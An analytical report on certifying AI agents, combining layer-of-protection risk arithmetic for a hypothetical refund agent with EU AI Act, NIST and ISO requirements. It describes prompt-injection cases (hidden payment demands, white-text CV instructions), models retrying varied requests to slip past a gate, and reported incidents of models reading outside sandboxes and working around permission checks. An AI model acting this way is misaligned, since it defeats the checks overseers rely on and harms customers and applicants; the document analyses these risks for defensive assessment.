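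Any method that starts from a list of accidents has trouble with open-ended tasks. HSL (2016), the British regulator's laboratory, warns that LOPA is not well suited to complex systems, where failures are often linked. It also finds independence hard to show when the same operator runs the process and responds to its alarms. An agent with email, a database and a command line can do damage in more ways than a team could list, whereas a tank can overflow in only a limited number of ways. F3269 avoids the need for a list by limiting measurable quantities such as speed and position. An assessor can do the same with an agent's payments and network connections, but has no equivalent measure of whether a reply misleads a customer.

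Finally, most of these barriers depend on having a safe state to return to. When the tank's valve closes, the petrol stays in the pipeline. Similarly, when a refund is blocked, the customer waits while a person looks at the case. But suppose the agent is exchanging a faulty heater in winter, and the gate stops it between cancelling the old order and placing the new one. Shutting the agent down leaves the customer with no heater and no order. A recovery function would have to restore the old order or pass the half-finished exchange to someone who can complete it. If the shop has no such function, F3269's coverage condition would keep exchanges out of the agent's operating envelope until the shop builds one.

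## Calculating credit for an agent with several safeguards

When an agent has several safeguards, an assessor needs to combine their effects into one estimate of the remaining risk. Refineries do this with layer of protection analysis, which multiplies failure rates. The same arithmetic works for the refund agent if the assessor multiplies the right rates.

### A year of injected demands

Suppose the agent reads 100,000 messages a year, and 200 of them contain a hidden demand to pay the attacker. This shop has an older payment tool with a destination field, so the model can send money anywhere, and each successful attack costs 5,000 euros. All figures for the shop are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

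The model obeys 1% of the injected demands, so it attempts two of these payments a year. If nothing else blocks them, the shop can expect to lose 10,000 euros a year.

The shop then adds a policy gate that compares each destination with the customer's records. The gate misses 1 forbidden payment in 100, perhaps because a fraudster has just added a card to the customer's profile. The expected number of losses falls to 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, and the expected annual loss to 100 euros. If the shop also limits the loss from any one attack to 200 euros, the expected annual loss falls to 4 euros.

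If the attackers reword their messages until the model obeys half of them, the number of attempted payments rises from two a year to 100.

| Safeguards in place | Annual loss if the model obeys 1% | Annual loss if the model obeys 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | €10,000 | €500,000 |
| Refusal training and cap | €400 | €20,000 |
| Refusal training and gate | €100 | €5,000 |
| Refusal training, gate and cap | €4 | €200 |

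At first, the model and the gate each cut the risk by a factor of 100. After the attackers adapt, the model cuts it only by a factor of 2, but the gate still cuts it by a factor of 100 because rewording a message doesn't change the customer's records.

That last step is a generous assumption. Attackers could also adapt to the gate by breaking into more customer accounts. If the gate's miss rate rose to 10%, the loss would be 50,000 euros a year without the cap and 2,000 with it.

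The shop also has to cap the total per customer or per day, because a limit of 200 euros per payment would let an attacker collect the same 5,000 euros in 25 payments. It has to accept that an honest customer returning a 900-euro tablet will wait for a member of staff.

### The formula

For one hazard and two safeguards, A and B, the calculation is:

expected annual loss = f × P(A fails) × P(B fails | A has failed) × S

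Here f is how many times a year the hazard arises, and S is the average loss when both safeguards fail. The vertical bar means "given that". A third safeguard adds another factor, its chance of failing given that A and B have both failed. The refund desk's first result was 200 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 5,000, or 100 euros.

Some hazards have more than one cause. A payment to the wrong card might start with an injected message or with the model misreading an order number. Chambers explains in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (2020) that analysts can apply the method to each initiating event separately. The analysis of the refund agent needs this separation because the model's refusal counts as a layer only against the injected message.

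An assessor who cares more about how often losses happen than how much they cost can compare their frequency with a target, as refineries do. If a certifier would accept one diverted payment in 20 years, the model and the gate together meet the target, with one expected every 50 years. Once the attackers adapt, the shop can expect one a year, which is 20 times the target rate. The cap doesn't help meet this target because it only makes losses smaller.

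Credit in euros depends on which safeguard the assessor counts first. Without a gate or refusal training, and assuming the model obeys every demand, 200 attacks would cost the shop a million euros. An assessor who counts the model first credits it with saving 990,000 euros and the gate with saving 9,900. Counting the gate first reverses the two figures. The AI developer and the gate's supplier would each want their own safeguard counted first. If the safeguards fail independently, assessors can avoid this problem by stating credit as a factor, because each safeguard divides the loss by 100 in either order.

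### Permitted mistakes and credit per hazard

The refund agent also makes mistakes when nobody attacks it. Suppose it grants a 50-euro refund 100 times a year to a customer who isn't entitled to one. The gate allows these refunds because they go to the original card, are under the cap, and break no other rule. They cost the shop 5,000 euros a year with or without the gate.

If all the safeguards are in place and attackers have not adapted, the shop's total expected loss is 5,004 euros, almost all of it from these mistakes. A second gate of the same kind could save at most 4 euros. A model that made half as many mistakes would save 2,500 euros, and a new rule that checks each claim against delivery records might save the same amount.

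A single credit for the whole agent would hide this. Across both hazards, adding the gate lowers the expected loss from 15,000 euros to 5,100, a factor of about 3. After the attackers adapt, the same gate lowers it from 505,000 euros to 10,000, a factor of about 50. The gate's overall credit changes because the mix of hazards has changed, even though the gate itself has not.

Certifiers therefore have to give credit separately for each hazard. A certificate could state that the gate reduces losses from diverted payments by a factor of 100 and losses from mistaken refunds by a factor of 1, which means no reduction.

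Refusal training needs the same treatment, because a model can do well against one hazard and badly against another. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card. But when tested as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Its injection results therefore don't justify credit for refusing users who openly ask for help with a crime.

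### When safeguards fail on the same message

Safety researchers recommend several safeguards because no single one is reliable enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that a system whose safety rests on one technique that fails 1% of the time will itself fail 1% of the time. How much a second technique helps depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first.

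Suppose that 180 of the 200 injected messages at the refund desk are crude and 20 are written by experts. The model and the gate each stop every crude attack but miss one in ten expert attacks. Each safeguard's average failure rate is still 1%, but the number of attacks that beat both is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year, which costs 1,000 euros instead of 100.

Multiplying the two averages gave the wrong answer because the attacks that get past the model all come from the experts, who are also better at beating the gate. The correct calculation uses the gate's failure rate on those attacks, which is 10%. Testing the gate on a mixed batch of attacks would not reveal this rate.

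*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect in gates that check agents' actions. Yang tested a layer of 174 fixed rules, which search an action's text for known patterns, and four AI models acting as judges. The test set had 1,119 actions, including 560 that a gate should block.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one of these judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

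Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)

The average is the geometric mean of the layers' own rates. For the two judges, n is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer. Under stricter scoring, which doesn't count passing an action to a human reviewer as stopping it, all four judges together were worth 1.65 layers. The rules and a single judge together were worth between 1.86 and 2.09 layers. Adding a judge from a different company made little difference.

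A component's own accuracy can also be a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services that cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%. With three judges already in place, the extra rules caught nothing that the existing safeguards had missed. An assessor should give no extra credit for the rules in that stack, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise the 20% improvement.

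The results favour combining different kinds of safeguard, but they have limits that matter for certification. The 1.3% is based on only seven actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang found no sign that the rules and the judges fail together but could not establish that they fail independently. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the gates. On a set of actions from a field the rules did not cover, the rule layer missed 52.9%, and a safeguard that misses that many adds little protection even if it fails independently of the others.

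Yang's judges were also separate from the agent, so the study did not measure how an agent's own refusals combine with a gate. An agent's refusal probably resembles an AI judge more than a fixed rule, because both depend on how a language model interprets the text. It is safer to assume that refusal training and an AI filter together count as well under two layers.

Research on software supports this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training made similar mistakes on the hard parts. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in programs written by different AI models, and a majority vote among five of them gave less than half the expected gain in reliability. *Builder, Defender,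 Breaker* also reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so shared failures may become more common.

### A term for common causes

Engineers often represent a shared cause with a beta factor, β, the share of a safeguard's failures that disable the other safeguard too. If two safeguards each fail with probability p, a simple version is:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

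The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 1% and β is 5%, the chance that both safeguards fail is 0.059%, compared with 0.01% if they failed independently. The refund desk's expected loss from injected demands therefore rises from 100 euros to about 590 euros.

A third safeguard with the same weakness barely helps. If the safeguards were independent, a third that failed 1% of the time would cut the loss to 1 euro. With the shared cause, the loss would still be about 501 euros, because the first term does not shrink. Yang's two judges correspond to a β slightly under one half. If that figure applied to the refund desk, the second safeguard would cut the original 10,000-euro loss only to about 4,600 euros.

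At the refund desk, a shared cause could be a single field in a form. Suppose the gate allows a payment to a new card if the agent has ticked "identity confirmed". A fraudster who tricks the model into ticking that box then gets past the gate as well. A gate that checks the payment records directly does not have this weakness.

The misconfigured tests that Anthropic disclosed had a similar structure. The models had been told that there was no internet connection, but a mistake had opened one. The same mistake therefore broke the isolation and removed a reason for the models to be careful. An assessor who had multiplied the failure rate of the isolation by that of the models' caution would have underestimated the risk.

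### A model that looks for a way round

Refusal training and architectural controls also depend on each other because the model can look for a weakness in the gate meant to stop it.

The gate's miss rate of 1 in 100 might come from a test in which the assessor replays forbidden payments, one at a time. But a model that has accepted an attacker's goal can read the reason for a refusal, change the payment and try again. Repeating an identical request achieves nothing against a deterministic gate, but if the model makes ten different requests, each with a separate 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.6%. The shop's expected loss would then be about 960 euros instead of 100. If the model finds a password that bypasses the gate, the measured miss rate is irrelevant.

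A more capable model can therefore raise the gate's failure rate even while training lowers the model's own. There is some evidence that models probe barriers in this way. During external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, by exploiting a vulnerability in the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

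Whether a model misuses a gap in a safeguard depends on its inclination as well as its skill at finding gaps. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. The newer models are generally more capable, so training seems able to reduce the inclination to misuse gaps even as models get better at finding them.

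If good training also limits the damage when a barrier has a gap, it earns some credit for that as well as for refusing the attack. But both benefits come from the same training and could disappear together, for instance when an injected message persuades the model that it has permission. An assessor who treated them as independent layers would therefore count one safeguard twice.

A better test of the gate would give a capable model the agent's own tools and have it try to get a forbidden payment through by any route. The share of attempts that succeed is closer to the conditional rate in the formula than the result of a replay test is. As with isolation, the assessor would need to repeat the test when a more capable model becomes available.

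### Which numbers an assessor can get

An assessor can find some of these inputs in an afternoon and has to guess others.

| Input | Where to get it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and refunds per year | The shop's logs | Little |
| Injected demands per year | Attacks that filters or staff have caught | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Share of demands the model obeys | Repeated attacks on this agent | New attacks, and models that recognise a test |
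| Share of forbidden payments the gate misses | Replayed payments and attempts to bypass the gate | Routes the testers did not find |
| How often both fail together | The same attacks run against both | Too few joint failures to count |
| Loss per successful attack | The cap and past payments | Harms with no obvious price, such as leaked data |
| Mistaken refunds per year | An audit of randomly chosen refunds | Auditors who can't find out what really happened |

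Assessors assume the joint failure rate more often than any other rate, although they can measure it. They can collect attack messages that the model obeys and check whether the gate stops the resulting payments. By the usual rule for tests without failures, stopping all of 300 such payments would support a miss rate of at most 1% for the gate on attacks that the model obeys. But if the model obeys only 1% of attacks, collecting those 300 takes about 30,000 attempts, which is feasible for an automated attacker on a copy of the shop's system but not for a human team.

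Predictions of how attackers will behave next year are guesses, and so are inferences from test results to real use when models recognise tests. A value of β taken from someone else's safeguards is little better. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which borrows ideas from nuclear power, concedes that failure probabilities are harder to assess for AI safeguards than for reactor safeguards.

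The process industry has had longer to collect data than assessors of agents have. The method's founding book appeared in 2001, and AIChE has since published guidance on choosing event frequencies and failure probabilities. The method still produces only order-of-magnitude estimates, and an assessor of agents can hardly claim more precision. The 4 euros in the first table would be 200 euros if the guess about adaptation were wrong.

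One way to handle the worst guess is to calculate the loss twice, first with the model's measured rate and then assuming that it obeys every injected demand. Medical device makers make a similar assumption of certain failure when they classify software. For the refund desk, the second calculation gives two losses from 200 attempts a year, which total 10,000 euros with the gate alone or 400 euros with the gate and the cap. If the shop can accept losing 400 euros a year, it doesn't much matter whether the model obeys 1% or 50% of injected demands, as long as the gate's miss rate doesn't rise when a model is trying to get past it.

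The same shortcut fails for the mistaken refunds. A model that always erred would approve every undeserved claim, and neither the gate nor the cap on each customer would stop a 50-euro payment. For that hazard, the assessor has to measure how well the model judges claims.

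## How European conformity assessment treats the two safeguards

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to assess the risks hazard by hazard, much as in the refund desk's calculation. A recruitment agent is a better example here than an ordinary refund agent, which falls outside these rules. The recruitment agent reads applicants' CVs, ranks them, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. Nannini and colleagues classify such an agent as high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

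### Separate duties for the model and the system

Suppose a software company builds the recruitment agent on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Under the Act, OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the software company is the provider of an AI system. An employer that uses the agent is a deployer and has its own duties.

OpenAI has to document the model for companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, OpenAI must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Refusal training mostly falls under these duties because the model's developer does it. But the duties concern large-scale dangers, such as a model that helps with major cyberattacks, so OpenAI could meet them without testing whether an applicant can improve a ranking by hiding an instruction in a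 CV.

The software company is responsible for the system, including its tools, permissions and human approvals. Nannini and colleagues point out that it also has to account for the model's known limitations in its own risk assessment. GPT-6 Sol sometimes obeys hidden instructions, so the company would have to plan for CVs that contain them.

The split also affects who supervises the agent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same corporate group makes both the agent and its model. If different companies make them, a national authority usually supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model.

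### What Articles 9, 14 and 15 require

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable. The order of preference is close to the one for medical devices. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the rest, and finally inform and train users.

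This order favours limits outside the model where they can remove a hazard completely. If the recruitment agent should never reject anyone without a person's approval, the company can withhold the agent's permission to send emails. Training the model to wait for approval would only make unapproved rejections rarer. A developer could still argue that training is part of the design, since the Act doesn't specify which kind of design comes first.

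Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A company could set a threshold for how often hidden instructions may change a ranking, but it would have to do so before testing.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, to a degree that fits its risks and autonomy. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, avoid trusting it too readily, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Someone who doesn't know how often the agent misranks candidates can hardly do the first two, so even oversight depends partly on evidence of how the agent behaves.

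Nannini and colleagues argue that instructing a model to accept oversight is not enough. A model's training text contains many examples of people evading oversight, and reinforcement learning may have rewarded the model for doing the same. They conclude that the provider has to enforce oversight from outside the model. The incidents of 2026 support this conclusion, since Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around permission checks on tasks for the company's own staff.

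The Act requires human intervention only where it is appropriate and proportionate, so the provider has to work out which actions need approval in advance. For an action nobody can undo, such as emailing a rejection, a review the next day may come too late. The paper suggests pausing only the steps that depend on the held action, so the agent can keep booking other interviews while a manager considers one rejection. Citing the legal scholar Fink, it also warns that requiring approval can turn the overseer into a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented.

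Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a provider may achieve it through backups or fail-safe plans. Cybersecurity means resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the system is used, what it produces or how it performs.

### Who carries out the assessment

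Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own product, with no independent body involved. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration. The same applies to most other stand-alone uses on the high-risk list, such as education and credit scoring.

Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for the product, which may involve a notified body.

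For most high-risk agents, the company that wants to sell the agent is the first to decide how much each safeguard counts. Authorities can later demand the company's documentation and, in some cases, the source code. A vague standard would leave a lot to the company's judgement.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has checked and cited in the Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, but then the burden of proof is on them. An ISO certificate gives no such presumption unless the Commission has cited the standard behind it.

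Developers of general-purpose models have a code of practice instead. The Omnibus states that such codes have limited legal effect and don't grant a presumption of conformity. A company could therefore one day gain that presumption for the permissions it sets around a model, but the model's developer can't gain it by following the code.

### New dates and unfinished standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

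Systems already on sale when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling its recruitment agent in November 2027, for example, can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption may not last long for an agent that is updated with each new model release.

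The standards are at different stages:

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Working draft, early 2026 |
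| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Working draft, early 2026 |

*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The other stages come from Nannini and colleagues, who wrote in April that none of those drafts had reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had shortened their procedure, hoping to finish by the end of 2026. But reviewers had filed over 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft alone, and White & Case wrote in the summer that many of the technical standards were still in development.

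EN 18286 covers how the provider organises its work. The provider has to identify which legal requirements apply to each system, choose a way to meet them, and monitor the system after sale. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements for its management, but not presumed to have an agent that resists hidden instructions or has tight enough permissions. The draft standards on risk, robustness and cybersecurity will matter far more for the choice between the two safeguards.

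Outsiders have had little chance to see how experts write those drafts. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained that private bodies were designing rules with far-reaching effects and that the Commission wasn't doing enough to keep the process open. The committee responsible shares its minutes and participant list only with participants. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons.

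The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration and accepts that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them. Anjinho nevertheless made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but it has not decided whether the public also has a right to the minutes.

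### The case for limits at the tool interface

Because the cybersecurity draft is confidential, outsiders have to infer its requirements for agents from the Act. Nannini and colleagues do this and make the strongest legal argument for architectural controls.

They start from the Act's requirement that a high-risk system resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use or performance. For an agent with tools, they argue, this means that the agent must not exceed the access rights of the person it works for, the model must not be able to bypass the access controls, and the provider must restrict open-ended powers such as running arbitrary code. They don't count telling a model not to delete files as a security control, because the model may not obey. In their view, the provider has to enforce the restriction at the tool interface by not offering the model a delete function.

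Their example is an agent that summarises a user's emails. It needs to read the inbox but not send or delete anything, so the provider should connect it only to the email service's read function, regardless of the model's instructions.

Nannini and colleagues say that they infer these requirements from the Act and do not report the wording of the confidential drafts. One of their tables is hard to reconcile with this, since it attributes the email example to the cybersecurity draft and adds that the draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. If the table is right, their argument has more support than they claim. Until the standard is public, it is safer to treat their argument as an interpretation of the Act.

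They cite Article 15(4) for all this, but in the Act as adopted, paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and the sentence about outside attackers is in paragraph 5.

The wording of paragraph 5 supports them only in part. It requires technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and doesn't mention permissions or tool interfaces. The conclusion still seems right for the email agent. Its task doesn't need the send function, so a provider that left it in would struggle to call that appropriate. The argument is weaker when the agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job. A recruitment agent that books interviews has to write to managers' calendars, and the Act doesn't specify how far the provider must narrow that access before the remaining risk is acceptable.

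### Whether robustness also demands evidence about behaviour

Suppose an applicant adds a line to their CV, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to rank it first. If the agent obeys, it uses no forbidden tool, because ranking candidates is its job. Tighter permissions would not prevent the harm to the other applicants.

Article 15 appears to cover this case because it protects the system's outputs as well as its use, and the attacks it lists include inputs designed to make the model err. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. A preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union also lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and poor robustness among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. A provider that documented only its permissions would therefore meet only part of Article 15.

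To answer the rest, the company has to test the system's behaviour. It could insert hidden instructions into several thousand CVs and compare the rankings with and without them. The Act sets no pass rate, so the company would choose its own until the standard on accuracy and robustness supplies one.

The evidence has to concern the whole system, so refusal training gets no separate credit. The company can score each CV in its own session, to keep an instruction in one from lowering the scores of the others, and strip out invisible text before the model reads the file. If the agent then ranks candidates correctly, the Act doesn't distinguish between results due to the model's training and results due to the software around it.

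Nannini and colleagues report that almost no validated methods exist for evaluating agents' behaviour, especially when several agents work together, and any result is less certain because some models can detect that they are being tested. An agent's permissions are easier to demonstrate than its behaviour, so providers may be tempted to fill their documentation with permissions and say little about behaviour. Under self-assessment, nobody would object before the agent goes on sale.

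EU lawmakers have explicitly named refusal training in a different context, the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban can also cover a system not intended for this if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The law's examples of safeguards include refusal training, output controls, filters and usage restrictions. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

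That list doesn't rank controls outside the model above training, and the ban establishes that EU law can count training as a safeguard when the provider demonstrates its effect. But the ban concerns content, where the output is itself the harm, so it doesn't settle how authorities should treat an agent that moves money or deletes files.

### Changes after the assessment

A conformity assessment describes the agent as it was when it was assessed. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. A change to the agent's intended purpose can also qualify. Anyone who makes such a change, including an employer who bought the agent, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

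Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to different kinds of change. When the recruitment agent chooses between tools that the provider documented and tested, it has not been modified in the legal sense. If it updates its own weights from managers' hiring decisions, the provider may need a new assessment unless the first one covered that learning.

Behavioural drift is harder to classify. Suppose the agent keeps notes on which candidates managers liked, and over six months it starts to rank applicants from two universities above everyone else. Nobody installed an update or changed the weights, but the agent no longer behaves like the one the provider assessed. The test for software changes in the Commission's general guide to product law depends on whether an update altered the product's functions in an unforeseen way, whether it raised the risk, and whether someone then made the product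 available again. That test was written for discrete updates, and six months of accumulated notes contain no single event to which it could apply.

Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with a baseline from the assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit. Architectural controls can reduce the problem in advance. If the software erases the notes after each vacancy, this drift cannot build up, and a fixed list of tools keeps a drifting agent from gaining new powers. Providers still need repeated tests to find out whether the rankings have become unfair.

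They conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace. In April they called this the current legal position, which was premature because the requirements did not apply then. For recruitment agents, the requirements will not apply until December 2027. From that date the conclusion seems sound, because a provider that can't detect a change in its agent can't show that the agent still complies.

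The rules on modification give architectural controls a practical advantage. When the company replaces GPT-6 Sol with a newer model, the email permission does not change, so the evidence for it remains valid. The behavioural evidence came from the old model, so the company has to produce new evidence for the replacement. It can plan for this in the first assessment by describing which replacements it expects and which tests each must pass.

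There is a gap between the two sets of duties when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the company becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and almost no employer or software company will come near that threshold. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that even a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's alignment. In that case nobody has a model provider's duties for the altered version, and only the system provider's own tests could reveal the damage.

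### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software. A high-risk AI system that meets this law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus copies this rule into the AI Act to make it more visible.

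A company could follow every available standard under the Cyber Resilience Act without testing its agent against hidden instructions. Nannini and colleagues report that the Act's general standards cover conventional weaknesses, such as poor authentication, insecure default settings and slow repair of known flaws, but not prompt injection, data poisoning or agents that gain privileges by combining tools. None of the planned product standards covers AI agents, and the working group on browsers agreed to exclude browsers with agent functions.

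The condition about the declaration should prevent the worst outcome, because the presumption doesn't extend to attacks on the model if the declaration doesn't cover them. But an authority would have to read the declaration closely to notice the omission. The presumption is also limited to cybersecurity, so the provider still has to establish accuracy and robustness under the AI Act.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The full requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first supporting standard to 18 November. That standard sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity, and more than 30 others are in preparation.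 An agent that customers use only through a website may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Agents outside the high-risk rules

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Many agents fall into that group because the Act classifies a system by its use, not by the power of its tools. In the taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues, agents for coding, marketing, research and personal assistance mostly have only transparency duties under the Act, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. PocketOS's coding agent could delete a company's production database, but writing code is not on the Act's high-risk list.

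The email summariser isn't on the list either, so Article 15 would not require its provider to remove the send function, though that would be sensible. The example still illustrates how the Article applies to an agent it does cover, such as one that summarises job applicants' emails in order to rank them.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act can require an agent to be secure but not to behave well in normal operation, and the EU's general product safety rules probably don't cover pure software. Nannini and colleagues find no EU regime that would require proof, before launch, that such an agent won't harm people while working as intended. More guidance may follow, since the AI Act's Advisory Forum reportedly discussed agents as a possible topic for its advice on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

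Almost every agent handles personal data, so data protection law applies whatever the agent's risk category under the AI Act. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the guidance holds the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for what the agent does with the data. It also requires the organisation to keep the agent's memory separate for each user and purpose, limit how long the agent keeps it, and make it possible to erase.

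The guidance adapts Meta's rule of two into a data protection test, under which an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The refund agent combines all three, so the shop would have to assign a person to oversee it or remove one of them.

This test gives refusal training no credit. An agent that obeys half of all hidden instructions and one that obeys 0.21% get the same result, because only the agent's inputs, access, powers and oversight count. A small business or an inspector can therefore apply the rule easily without attack data. But the rule gives a shop no reason to pay for the more robust model, even though the difference matters a great deal if the overseer is busy.

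## What NIST, ISO, supervisors and private certificates ask for

A company whose agent falls outside the EU's high-risk rules may still have to satisfy a large customer, a financial supervisor or an insurer. It can cite voluntary frameworks and private certificates, but these differ a lot in what an assessor examines. Some cover only how the company manages AI in general, so they provide weak evidence about any one agent.

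### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides a company's work on AI risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. At the refund desk, the shop would make someone responsible for the agent, work out what could go wrong, measure how often it does, and act on the results. The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework is guidance and offers no direct way to get certified. A supplier that claims to follow it has usually assessed itself.

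NIST's suggested actions list architectural controls alongside model training without ranking them, so the company chooses. In the copy on myctrl.tools, a website that collects control frameworks, the security countermeasures include authentication, throttling (limiting how often someone can call a system) and "robust ML approaches". Authentication and throttling act outside the model, while robust machine learning would include training the model against attacks. NIST also suggests sharing attack patterns with organisations that run similar systems. This would help shops that use the same model, because a message that works against one refund agent may well work against the others.

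NIST's supplement on generative AI has an action that myctrl.tools lists as *Conduct adversarial testing at a regular cadence*. The action doesn't specify an interval, a number of attempts or a pass rate, so a company that tried ten attack messages every January could reasonably say it had done this.

### NIST's work on agents

In February 2026 NIST began work on standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to help industry write agent standards, support open-source protocols, and fund or carry out research on agent security and identity. The announcement set no requirements, but NIST used it to invite comments on a request for information about agent security and a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation.

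Many architectural controls depend on the agent having its own identity. If the refund agent logs in as the manager, the payment system can't distinguish the agent's refunds from the manager's, so it can't apply a lower limit to the agent. Unlike refusal training, a separate identity lets the system cap the agent's spending and lets an investigator later trace a payment to the agent.

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal systems. In August 2025 it proposed a set of overlays for AI, which are selections from the catalogue adjusted for particular kinds of system. One overlay is for single agents and another is for groups of agents. The catalogue mainly covers matters such as access, logging and network boundaries, and under its companion guide assessors examine records, interview staff and test the controls. Overlays built from the catalogue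 will probably cover permissions in much more detail than model behaviour.

The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part in this work early because the resulting standards could influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions. If they do, a bank might have to answer NIST's questions about its agents even though no law requires it to.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the missing agent

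An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the policies, governance structures and management processes of a whole organisation (Sigman, 2026, *What is AIUC-1*). The evidence for it is therefore mostly about how people make and review decisions.

Suppose two shops hold this certificate. The first uses a payment tool with no destination field. The second lets its agent send money to any card and relies on the model to refuse fraudsters. If both assessed the risk, recorded their reasons and made someone responsible, both could keep their certificates. An insurer would be wrong to give them the same credit for preventing diverted refunds.

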